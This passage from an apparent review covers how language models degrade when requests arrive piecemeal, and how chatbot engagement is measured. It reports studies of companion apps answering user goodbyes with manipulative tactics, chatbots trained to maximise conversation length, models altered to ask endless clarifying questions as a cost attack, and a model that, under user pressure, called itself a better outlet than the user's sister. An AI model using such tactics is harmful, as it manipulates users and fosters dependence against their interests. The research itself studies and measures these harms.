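average performance P = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N

aptitude A = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability U = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

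Aptitude is roughly how well the model does on a good attempt, and unreliability is the difference in performance between a good attempt and a bad one. Both are calculated for each instruction and then averaged over instructions.

In an invented example with eleven runs, the 10th percentile is the second-lowest score and the 90th is the second-highest.

| | Scores, from lowest to highest | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
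|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instruction | 80, 85, 88, 90, 90, 90, 92, 92, 95, 95, 98 | 90.5 | 95 | 10 |
| One shard at a time | 20, 35, 50, 60, 65, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 92 | 65.6 | 90 | 55 |

The average score falls by 25 points, mostly because the bad runs get much worse. The good runs are nearly as good as before.

In the real results, too, sharding lowered aptitude by 15% and raised unreliability by 112%. The more able models were also more reliable when they received the full instruction. When they received one shard at a time, all the models were about equally unreliable, with good and bad runs of the same instruction around 50 points apart.

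The metrics don't fully separate aptitude from unreliability, because four of the six tasks are marked right or wrong, so each run scores 0 or 100. By the usual way of calculating percentiles, a model that solves a problem in two of ten runs and one that solves it in eight both have an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. A steep fall in the success rate can therefore leave aptitude unchanged, and the small loss of aptitude is partly a result of how aptitude is defined. The fall in the average score doesn't have this problem.

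Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. In the first version of the study, setting GPT-4o's temperature to zero cut its unreliability on full instructions from 17.8 to 2.8. Its unreliability in sharded conversations stayed at about 30, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. One different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

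### Is the model forgetting?

A memory failure seems an unlikely explanation for these results, because the conversations are short and every shard is still in the model's input when it gives its last answer. Laban and colleagues also tested two ways of repeating the facts on the four right-or-wrong tasks. In one, each message repeated all the earlier shards along with the new one. In the other, the conversation ran as usual and then a last message restated everything.

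| Condition | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full instruction | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All shards at once | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One shard at a time | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| Each message repeats the earlier shards | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| A last message restates everything | 76.6 | 66.5 |

In the bottom row, the last message contains everything in the list of shards, yet GPT-4o scores 14 points lower than when it receives only that list. Forgetting can't explain this remaining loss, so the cause must be in the conversation before the last message.

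Memory tools don't help much. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave GPT-4o-mini the memory system from Mem0. Its average on tasks whose instructions arrived in pieces rose from 53.6 to 56.5, compared with 86.9 when it received the full instructions at once. Summarising the conversation instead raised the average to 54.7.

Translation was the exception. Laban and colleagues gave the two models a ten-sentence German document to translate, two sentences at a time, and neither model got worse. Each new pair of sentences adds to the translation without changing the earlier part, whereas a new fact about melting snowballs changes the whole answer.

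So the test mainly measures how well models use facts, while the benchmarks in the previous section measure how well they recall them. Zhu and Yuan's models also failed at using facts. Models may also neglect some of what they are told, since Laban and colleagues found that they adjust their answers mainly to the first and last messages and pay less attention to those in the middle.

### Early guesses

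Laban and colleagues blame the model's habit of answering too soon. It fills the gaps in the request with assumptions and offers a complete solution. When more facts arrive, it patches this solution instead of starting again, so the answers grow longer and keep parts that no longer fit. Long replies make the problem worse because they contain more assumptions, which the model can later mistake for the user's requirements. This may be why extra reasoning didn't help, since the two reasoning models' replies were a third longer than those of the others.

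The account fits the example of Jay's snowballs well, but it is based on patterns in finished conversations, and a hard problem could cause both long replies and wrong answers. Later researchers have tested the causes by changing something and rerunning the conversation.

### Misread intentions

For Liu, Zhu and colleagues, guessing early is sensible behaviour. Developers train models to be helpful, users dislike assistants that keep asking questions, and a provisional answer to a vague request is often what people want. The trouble starts with the next message. The user adds a fragment ("he's trying to get to 60") without saying whether the previous answer was any good, and the model takes the fragment as approval. They write the model's chance of giving a reply R after a conversation C as

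P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

where the sum runs over the possible intentions I. The first factor is the ability to carry out a clear request. The second is the ability to work out what the request is, and in their view only this one suffers in conversation.

To test this, they put a second model, a "mediator", between the user and the assistant. The mediator reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request for the assistant. It follows a few rules that another model worked out by comparing failed conversations with the full instructions for the same tasks.

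| Model | Full instruction | One shard at a time | With the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The mediator recovers 20 to 24 points in each case. This large gain could come from a better reading of the user, from a cleaner input, or from both, because the assistant now receives only the rewritten request and not its own earlier replies. One of the rules for maths problems also requires the mediator to use only what the user said and ignore the assistant's answers.

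Liu, Zhu and colleagues argue that the user's intention is hard to recover because people leave things out. Their argument explains a wrong answer after the third shard much better than one after the last, because by the last message in this test the user has left nothing out. A model that receives the same fragments as a list solves the task nearly as well as ever.

### The model's own replies

If a model's earlier replies cause the loss, removing them should help. Huang, Choshen and colleagues tested this in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) and recovered part of the loss on the sharded maths problems. They also tested four models, the strongest being GPT-5.2, on real chats from two public collections. A GPT-5 judge compared each model's reply after the full conversation with its reply after the same conversation without its earlier replies.

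Replacing every earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave better results than keeping the replies in full, partly because the models then stopped repeating themselves. Keeping only the last exchange was often good enough. Keeping the user's messages and dropping all the replies lowered quality a little, and dropping everything lowered it a lot.

Huang and colleagues use the term "context pollution" for the harm that a model's earlier replies do to its later ones. In one example, a user has code for a method called UMAP and asks for t-SNE instead, and the model carries over a setting that only UMAP uses. A second model labelled 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 replies (14.3%) as polluted. Most often, the reply kept to the content or style of an earlier one after the user had asked for something else.

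To check whether length alone was responsible, they replaced the old replies in the main categories of flagged cases with unrelated text of the same length. Every case of pollution disappeared. This rules out length alone as the cause, but the result was almost inevitable, since a model can't repeat a false claim from a reply that has been removed.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reused the sharded tasks in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. They took finished conversations with five models, replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7, recovering roughly a seventh of the average gap of about 19 points between full and sharded instructions in the same models.

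The average effect was small, but there were large effects in both directions. On the right-or-wrong tasks, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Scores rose by 22 points for tool calls and fell by 13 for Python functions, perhaps because earlier drafts of a program contain work worth keeping. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 15 points lower. Neutral text as long as the original replies had almost the same effect as the single word, so here too length wasn't the reason.

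Li, Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time, a method they call Turn Surgery, in 237 conversations where the model had done clearly worse than with the full instruction. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement improved the final score. This overstates the method's effect, because there were about six replacements per conversation and a model that failed once may succeed on a second run. For 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, an open model, they therefore compared each replacement with a plain rerun. The replacements scored 8.5 points higher on average. Of 219 replacements, 57 did better than the rerun, 127 made no difference and 35 did worse.

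Old replies therefore harm some conversations and help others, so deleting them all is a poor remedy. The harmful replies aren't simply the most recent ones, since a reply's distance from the end of the conversation had almost no relation to its effect. The same experiment also limits how much of the total loss the replies can explain, but it keeps the user's original messages, and a real user might have written something different after reading "Acknowledged".

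### Newer models and requests that change

Models from 2026 still do worse when a request arrives in pieces. Li, Li and colleagues tested all six tasks, scored only the final reply, and measured a gap of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.4 for Grok 4.5, compared with 19.3 for GPT-4o. Grok 4.5 had the best score with full instructions but not the smallest gap. In the mediator study, GPT-5.2 did worse than the much older GPT-4o-mini when the shards came one at a time. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because the mediator study leaves out captions and summaries, but neither suggests that a better model automatically handles requests that arrive in pieces better.

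Users also change their minds. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, built conversations in which the user reveals a new detail, revises an old one, or switches to a related task that shares some details with the first. The dinner host did all three, and the request for a shopping list was the switch.

Their method works backwards. It starts from a problem with a known answer, makes that problem the user's final request, and invents earlier messages that lead up to it. The original test can then mark the last answer without an LLM judge. These are the results for GPT-5.5, with each kind of change occurring twice:

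| Conversation | Maths | Database queries | Web search | Fixing software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole request at once | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Two details revealed later | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Two details revised | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Two switches of task | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| All six changes | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

GPT-5.5 loses only three points on maths when details are revealed late, while GPT-5.2 lost 25 on sharded maths in the mediator study. The newer model may be better at handling late details. But its test also has fewer of them, and the messages include signposts such as "Wait, I forgot to mention", which show that the earlier answer rested on incomplete facts. If signposts make that much difference, the result supports the intent-mismatch account. Nobody has yet run both tests on the same model with and without signposts.

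Switching tasks was the hardest change for maths and database queries. Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 after each message to state what the user currently wanted, and another model marked the answer. GPT-5.1 was right 98% of the time with two late details but only 82% with two switches. When GPT-5.5 received a correct statement of the current request with every message, its score on database queries with switches rose from 65% to 75%, below the 80% for a single request. The difficulty is partly in working out what the user wants and partly in acting on it while the old material is still in the conversation.

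The software results need careful interpretation. There were only 50 problems, so each is worth two points. Three other models scored 0 after all six changes. One of them, GPT-5.1, did so because it reached its limit of 100 tool calls per message, mostly by searching through files.

### Do real users talk like this?

Laban and colleagues accept that revealing exactly one fact per message is unrealistic and possibly adversarial, and they tested whether the pace matters. They split each of 31 instructions into different numbers of shards, from two to eight, and ran them with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both models were already much less reliable with two shards, and splitting the instructions further made little difference. A user who leaves out one important detail and adds it in the next message may therefore see much of the same drop in reliability.

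A stronger objection is that many real conversations don't have this structure. Huang and colleagues point out that sharded conversations contain no changes of subject and no follow-up questions that stand alone. In the chats they examined, 36.4% of the later user messages were self-contained. Such messages, for example a question about how to store leftover soup, are more like the translation task, and a model could answer them without combining information from several messages. The fall from 90 to 65 therefore applies to one kind of conversation, in which a single answer, such as a shopping list for the dinner, depends on facts scattered over several messages.

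Laban and colleagues believe they have underestimated the problem, because their simulated user never misunderstands or gives up, and always supplies every fact in the end. But it also never says "no, that's wrong", as a real person might, and a plain correction could rescue some of the lost conversations. The experiments therefore don't show whether the loss with real users is larger or smaller.

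### Training models to wait

A model that solves a problem when given all the facts at once clearly has the ability to solve it. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) uses this to make the model its own teacher, in two stages.

The first stage is ordinary fine-tuning on sharded maths conversations. In the examples, the assistant waits or asks for a specific missing fact, and answers only after the last shard. The final answers are correct answers that the model itself gave when it received the same problem as a single list.

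In the second stage, the model handles each problem in two ways. The teacher receives all the shards at once. The student goes through the conversation and writes its own replies along the way. At the final answer both have the same facts, and the training adjusts the student so that its probabilities for each next word move closer to the teacher's. They measure success by the share of the gap that training closes:

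recovery rate = (trained, in pieces − original, in pieces) / (original, all at once − original, in pieces)

For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, this is (82.4 − 61.2) / (89.4 − 61.2), or 75%.

| Model | All at once, before training | In pieces, before | In pieces, after | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 | 76% |
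| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 | 82% |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 | 75% |

The training lowered the smallest model's score from 60.2 to 52.6 on problems that arrive all at once. The other models lost at most 4.4 points. With a little extra training on the answer format, the gains largely carried over to database queries and tool calls. Four methods without training, such as instructing the model to wait or having a judge hold back its early answers, helped little or made results worse.

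Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 44.7 to 55.6 after the first training stage, which mainly teaches the model to stop guessing. A second stage raised it to 60.0 when the earlier replies in the conversation were prewritten, and to 71.7 when they were the model's own. Early guessing therefore seems to be part of the problem, but a model also has to learn to answer well after its own earlier replies.

These are small models from 2024, the test has only about 100 problems, and the training conversations were made the same way as the test. Chen and colleagues did test conversations in which the user states false values and later corrects them, and the trained Llama 3.1 8B kept about the same accuracy. Outside maths, people don't always want an assistant to wait before answering. Someone who asks for a dessert expects a suggestion, and an assistant that replied with another question each time would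 annoy them but still score well on this test.

In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL with Verifiable Accuracy*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to reward the model both for correct answers and for abstaining. In *MT-OSC*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and fit more of the conversation into a limited input.

### Finding the message that went wrong

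When a model has gone wrong partway through a conversation, starting a new chat with all the facts in one message works well. Laban and colleagues recommend this, but the user has to do the work. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) presents Loci, a method meant to find the particular misunderstanding and repair only that. Loci treats the assistant's understanding as a list of notes, one per exchange, each of which rules out some of the things the user might want. When the user rejects a proposal, at least one note must be wrong.

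Loci gives each possible target x a probability b(x), based on how many notes it contradicts and how reliable notes usually are. The suspicion attached to a note is then the total probability of the targets that it rules out:

c = Σ b(x), summed over every x that the note excludes

Suppose a user looking for a flight says "not before 6 p.m.", but the assistant records that the flight must leave before 6 p.m. It also records that the flight must be direct. The user rejects its proposal, and three flights remain possible (the probabilities are invented).

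| Flight | Probability | Excluded by "before 6 p.m." | Excluded by "direct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 p.m., direct | 0.7 | yes | no |
| 4 p.m., one stop | 0.2 | no | yes |
| 8 p.m., one stop | 0.1 | yes | yes |

The note about the time gets 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 and the note about direct flights gets 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the time is more likely to be the mistake. Loci deletes a note without asking if its score is very high. If the score is middling, Loci has the assistant check with the user, and if it is low, the conversation continues as before.

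Morosini and colleagues tested this on a guessing game like Twenty Questions, with Llama 3.1 8B both asking and answering. After a first wrong guess, Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer further interactions than the best of the simpler methods, such as checking the latest note first or starting again. It also needed 41% fewer than when Llama itself picked out the suspicious notes under the same repair procedure, so the model is apparently not good at identifying which answers it misread. The gain was smaller on more realistic dialogues, in which users state requirements for things like hotels and the researchers had planted the errors, with 2.63 further interactions against 3.17.

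The method needs a complete list of the things the user might want. Such a list exists for flights but not for most conversations. The method also assumes that the user's wishes stay the same, so Loci could not distinguish a host who raises the budget halfway through from one whom the assistant had misunderstood.

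## Measuring engagement

The number of exchanges in a conversation is one measure of engagement, but a high count can be good or bad. Morosini and colleagues treated each further exchange before the assistant got the answer right as a burden on the user. The operator of a companion app, where people chat with an artificial friend, could consider the same count a success.

Engagement can be high even when engagingness, the rating of how enjoyable a chat was, is low. A user may send eight messages, for example, but be angry in the last few. Ratings also change with exposure. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people spent a month talking to AI that either sought a personal relationship with them or avoided one. In the first conversation, they rated the relationship-seeking AI 11 percentage points more engaging. Its appeal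 then declined, and over the whole month they found it no more helpful than the other kind (a difference of 0.2 points). A questionnaire given only after the first session would have measured its appeal near the peak.

### Exchanges, minutes, words and return visits

Most engagement measures are averages over a log of sessions, where a session is one sitting:

exchanges per session = exchanges in all sessions / number of sessions

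session time = minutes in all sessions / number of sessions

message length = words in all user messages / number of user messages

day-X retention = new users who chat on day X after their first conversation / all new users in the group

Each formula depends on a choice about what to count. Day-30 retention counts someone who comes back on days 29 and 31 but not on day 30 as lost. For the session measures, the developer has to choose how long a silence must last to end a session. If the dinner host spends an hour looking through the cupboards after exchange 4, the log may show two sessions of four exchanges instead of one of eight, which halves the average number of exchanges per session.

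The measures can also rank the same apps differently. Suppose 100 people each try one app for a single session of 20 exchanges and never return, while another 100 people each use a second app on ten days, for 5 exchanges at a time. The first app has more exchanges per session, but the second has more in total, 5,000 to 2,000. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (2022), a book on search by conversation, therefore treats turns per session as a short-term signal and sessions per user as a long-term one.

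A similar trade-off appears in real logs. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) examined the records of Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot. The 10% of users with the most sessions had fewer exchanges per session than average, and the 10% with the longest sessions came back less often. These correlations don't show that long conversations discourage people from returning. Some people may have got what they wanted in one session.

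Microsoft designed XiaoIce, a companion chatbot it launched in China in 2014, to maximize the number of exchanges per session. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) call this measure "conversation-turns per session" in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, and their numbered sample dialogues count a message and its reply as one turn. XiaoIce averaged 23 turns per session, which they describe as more than other chatbots and even human conversations achieved.

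Averages like this are sensitive to a few extreme sessions. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) lists a longest session of 7,151 turns over more than 29 hours, or about one turn every 15 seconds. Adding that session to 999 sessions of 8 turns each raises the average from 8 to 15. The paper counts such long sessions as evidence of XiaoIce's value in people's daily lives, but a 29-hour chat might instead be a sign of harm to the user's daily life.

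Zhou and colleagues knew that a developer could inflate conversation length. A chatbot that keeps asking "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can lengthen the current conversation, while useful skills, such as booking a ticket, can shorten it by getting the job done sooner. They therefore averaged it over millions of active users and a long period, typically one to six months. They argue that few people will keep talking to a bot that gives bland replies, while an efficient one builds trust and leads to more conversation later.

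This is a good argument for measuring over months instead of minutes, but the average should be reported with the number of active users, because it can rise when people leave. If 50 enthusiasts average 30 exchanges per session and 50 casual users average 10, with equally many sessions each, the overall average is 20. If the casual users get bored and leave, it rises to 30. Zhou and colleagues track both measures, so they would see the loss.

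### Training a chatbot to be hard to leave

Chai Research runs a companion app on which people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the company's attempt to raise engagement directly. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on novels, because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland. For each message, the chatbot drafted four replies, a smaller reward model scored them, and the app sent the one with the highest score.

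The reward model needed examples of good and bad replies. Instead of paying people to judge them, the researchers took labels from users' behaviour in a dataset of 50 million partial conversations. They tried three such signals:

- *Continuation.* A reply is good if the user goes on writing after it. In the simplest version, only the last reply of each conversation is bad. In another, the last two are.
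- *No retry.* A reply is good unless the user pressed the button that asks for a different version.
- *Stars.* The app asks users to rate about 5% of replies from one to four stars, and a reply is good if it gets enough of them.

By the first signal, the almond cake in the dinner conversation counts as a good reply because the host wrote back to complain, and the shopping list counts as a bad one because the host left after receiving it. The second signal does no better here, since the host objected in words and never pressed a button. But Chai's users came to chat, so a reply that ends their conversation is more likely to be a dull one.

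The researchers tested each reward model in an A/B test, which randomly splits users between two versions of a product, and compared conversation lengths over about twelve hours. A reward model trained on 12 million examples of the continuation signal made conversations about 51% longer than those with no reward model. To measure retention, they assigned a group of new users to each version and followed them for thirty days. The table shows the changes relative to the chatbot without a reward model.

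| What the reward model learned to predict | Exchanges per session | Retry rate | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another version | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The signal that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Using the retry signal to avoid replies that users wanted to replace barely lengthened sessions, but it improved retention after a month about twice as much. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the combined signal's lead over the retry signal is uncertain. The figures are also relative, so if 10% of users had stayed without a reward model, a 30.3% increase would mean that about 13% stayed with one.

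Star ratings were a weaker guide. Training on replies with at least two or three stars lengthened conversations by 9% or 10%, while training only on four-star replies had no clear effect. Since 84% of all ratings were four stars, the top rating did little to identify the replies people liked best. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding bad replies matters more than finding excellent ones.

These numbers also reflect factors other than the content of the replies. Adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%, and adding two seconds by 6%. The write-up is also rough, with "X%" in place of several results, and GPT-J is a weak model by current standards. The comparison between signals is still useful because few companies publish such experiments on their own users.

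Irvine and colleagues make a reasonable case for measuring behaviour. People use social chatbots for entertainment, they argue, and those who find one captivating will talk for longer and come back. Human ratings are subjective, expensive and hard to scale, and word-overlap metrics give creative replies low scores. Measuring behaviour also avoids some of the problems with questionnaires, because nobody has to remember the whole conversation or choose between a 3 and a 4, and the judgement comes from the person who had the conversation instead of a paid reader. The case is stronger for retention than for length, since returning after a month takes a new decision and continuing a chat only takes another message.

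### What a longer conversation means

The dinner host wanted a menu, and exchange 7 was needed only because of the mistake with the almond cake. That mistake raised the number of exchanges from seven to eight, which increased measured engagement by 14%. An assistant that had proposed a complete and safe menu in its first reply would have scored lowest on this measure. But a short conversation isn't always good, because users also leave early when they give up.

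Fixing the length of a conversation is one way to separate length from quality. In *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built two chatbots with GPT-4 for the workplace messaging service Slack and instructed them to hold conversations of 0, 3, 5 or 7 turns. Participants asked some questions that invite discussion and some that don't. The quality of the conversations didn't differ drastically between lengths, and participants' reactions were mixed. This short conference paper covers only one model, so it can't establish that length never matters. But its results don't support the assumption that people like a conversation more because it has more turns. Huang, Lin and colleagues advise against mistaking a change in the form of the text for a change in its content.

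A more specific measure is whether the conversation continued after it should have ended. *Asking Forever* (Coalson, Fang and Hong, 2026) uses the term "turn amplification" for a model prolonging a conversation past the point where it should have fully answered the user's original question. Typically, the model asks one clarifying question after another, each of which looks helpful, and the user never gets the answer.

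The audit starts each conversation with a question from a single-turn benchmark, which the model could answer in one reply. After each reply, a judge model, Qwen2.5-32B, checks whether the assistant has completely answered the original question. If not, the judge model writes the user's next message, and the conversation continues until the assistant answers the question or reaches a fixed limit. The simulated user cooperates with any clarifying questions in the easy version, and also presses for a full answer in the hard version. The score is the number of replies needed to finish.

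Four open models with between 3 and 22 billion parameters needed an average of 1.0 or 1.1 replies, both on everyday requests and on maths problems. When the researchers altered the models to prolong conversations, the average rose to as many as 9.9 replies. A developer or an attacker can therefore induce long strings of clarifying questions, but the audit did not find this behaviour in unmodified models.

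The audit's judge checks whether an answer is complete but not whether it is correct, so a confident wrong answer ends the conversation in one reply and gets a perfect score. The audit's questions also contain everything the model needs, whereas a clarifying question may be the best reply when a request arrives in pieces, like those of Laban and colleagues.

Coalson and colleagues study turn amplification as an attack that raises a company's costs. The model's input grows with each turn, so every extra exchange costs the operator more than the last. For a companion app that sells advertising or subscriptions, the extra exchanges can also bring in money. Whether a company wants longer conversations therefore depends partly on how it makes money.

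### Four weeks with a chatbot

None of these measures covers how the conversations affect people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of those effects by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The 981 participants used ChatGPT with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of format (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive "engaging" voice) and topic (personal, non-personal or freely chosen).

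The researchers used questionnaires to measure four outcomes: loneliness (the feeling of isolation), socialisation (actual contact with family and friends), emotional dependence (distress at being separated from the chatbot and a sense of needing it) and problematic use (excessive or compulsive use with harmful consequences). They measured engagement in minutes per day instead of messages, because someone who types may put several questions into one message, while someone who speaks may ask them one at a time.

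People assigned to text spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 6.16 for the engaging voice, which was 42% longer than text. People who could choose their own topics averaged 6.02 minutes, compared with 5.12 for those with personal topics and 4.92 for those with non-personal ones. Because people were randomly assigned to versions, these differences are effects of the design.

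After adjustment for time spent, people who used either voice, including the engaging one, ended the four weeks slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, and reported less problematic use. People who discussed personal topics were a little lonelier but less dependent than people who could choose any topic. All these effects were small, with coefficients between 0.03 and 0.11 on scales from 1 to 4 or 1 to 5.

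People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the study, saw less of other people, depended more on the chatbot and reported more problematic use. Longer use may not have caused these outcomes, because the study did not assign people to use the chatbot for longer. The analysis adjusts for how lonely each person was at the start, but it can't rule out a cause that appeared later. For example, someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more.

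The adjustment for time also weakens the comparison between text and voice. Six minutes a day was about average for the engaging voice but well above average for text. Comparing people at six minutes therefore matches ordinary users of the engaging voice with unusually keen users of text, which partly undoes the random assignment. The advantage of the voices also disappeared among people who used them for longer. Among heavy users, those with the neutral voice had less contact with other people and more problematic use than those with text.

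The trial by Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot. Over the four weeks, loneliness fell slightly in all conditions, and so did contact with other people, but holidays or the season could explain both. The trial can compare one kind of chatbot use with another, but it can't show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), from the same project, adds data from ordinary ChatGPT use. Heavy use, such as that of the top tenth of users, was again associated with signs of emotional dependence and less contact with others. Most people used the chatbot in fairly neutral or practical ways, and emotional conversations were concentrated in a small group of heavy users. Average minutes per user would therefore mostly describe the neutral or practical users, but the people most likely to be struggling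 would raise the average.

### When the user says goodbye

Engagement can also rise because leaving has become harder. People often tell a chatbot that they are going, which gives it a chance to respond. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three collections of chats. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, with rates above 50% in some of the longest.

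They then audited six companion apps. In each conversation, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers classified the apps' answers to the goodbye, 200 per app. They judged 59% of the answers manipulative for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. They judged none manipulative for the sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs for mental wellness. The average is 37.4% without Flourish and 31% with it.

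The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too early. Other replies implied that the chatbot would suffer, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss by leaving, or described physically holding the user back. A few ignored the farewell.

The audit shows that the apps produce such messages, but not that anyone designed them to. On some of the apps, the chatbot plays a character, and a melodramatic character may object to a goodbye because that is its role. Training could also produce the tactics unintentionally. Chai's continuation signal, for example, counts any reply as good if it gets a departing user to write once more. However, Chai's app had the lowest rate of such messages among the five, so that signal alone doesn't predict which apps send them most often.

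To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave either a friendly goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended in one of these replies, or in a neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app (last column).

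| Reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intent to quit the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Protests that it is too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

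Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer than an ordinary goodbye did. Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, which drew short messages of about five words ("Sure what is it?"), but neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after all five tactics, with some telling the chatbot off, but it didn't make them stay longer. In 250 of the conversations that continued, 75.4% of people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 42.8% were polite about it, as if they didn't want to hurt the chatbot's feelings. After the study, participants on Reddit called the chatbot "clingy" and "possessive".

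A log would record the message "I'm leaving now" as engagement because it adds to the counts of messages, words and seconds, just as a message from someone enjoying the conversation does.

The last column partly supports Zhou and colleagues' argument about XiaoIce that tricks which lengthen a conversation lose the operator users in the long run. Begging, grabbing and demanding an answer all made people more likely to say they would quit. The hint was by far the most effective tactic, and people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but it had no significant effect on whether they said they would quit the app, warn others about it or want to see the company sued. Even measuring retention might therefore fail to detect the tactic. In a further experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship.

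The participants were paid and had to send a prewritten farewell to a chatbot they had just met, and their intent to quit concerned a fictional app. No such experiment has shown how real users of these apps behave over months. De Freitas and colleagues also point out that earlier research found companions can relieve loneliness. They object specifically to prolonging a conversation after the user has decided to end it.

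### Scoring effects on people without any people

A trial like OpenAI and MIT's takes weeks and covers one product. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) offers a quicker method, scoring how models treat simulated users. Its 809 criteria, drawn from 26 existing and newly submitted benchmarks, each describe one observable behaviour. Of these behaviours, 460 are desirable, such as encouraging contact with friends, and 349 are undesirable, such as claiming to understand the user better than anyone else does.

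For each criterion, a language model wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. That makes six conversations per criterion and model, or 48,540 for all ten models. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user for up to six exchanges, with instructions to provoke a failure and make particular moves at set points, such as rejecting the model's last answer or bringing up a deadline. GPT-5.6 Luna then read the whole conversation and judged whether the behaviour had occurred.

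The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the undesirable behaviour in 53.1%. GPT-5.6 Terra had the best scores, with 75.1% for desirable behaviour and 68.4% for avoiding undesirable behaviour. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the lowest, with 59.2% and 29.8%. The gap between the two models was 16 points on the first score and 39 points on the second. The two sets of criteria cover different behaviours, so the lower average for avoidance doesn't prove that avoiding undesirable behaviour is harder than showing desirable behaviour.

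A benchmark of emotional dependence includes several criteria for behaviours that raise engagement. On average, the models avoided the undesirable behaviours only 35% of the time. They avoided pet names and terms of endearment in 13.3% of conversations, and avoided inviting the user to continue or come back in only 1.7%. The benchmark ran six conversations with each of ten models, so 1.7% is one conversation in sixty. This low figure probably reflects a strict criterion as well as the models' habits, because assistants routinely end replies by offering more help. The dinner assistant made three such offers after the shopping list, so it might well have failed this criterion too.

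Other failures appeared only when the user persisted. In one conversation, a user felt unheard after their sister responded to a complaint about work with unwanted advice. When the user asked whether Gemini 3.7 Flash understood them better than their sister did, the model at first said that its answers were different from human understanding. After the user pushed the comparison further, the model described itself as a better outlet than "a flawed human conversation". Scoring only the first reply would not have detected this failure, and counting exchanges would have shown only that the conversation was slightly longer.

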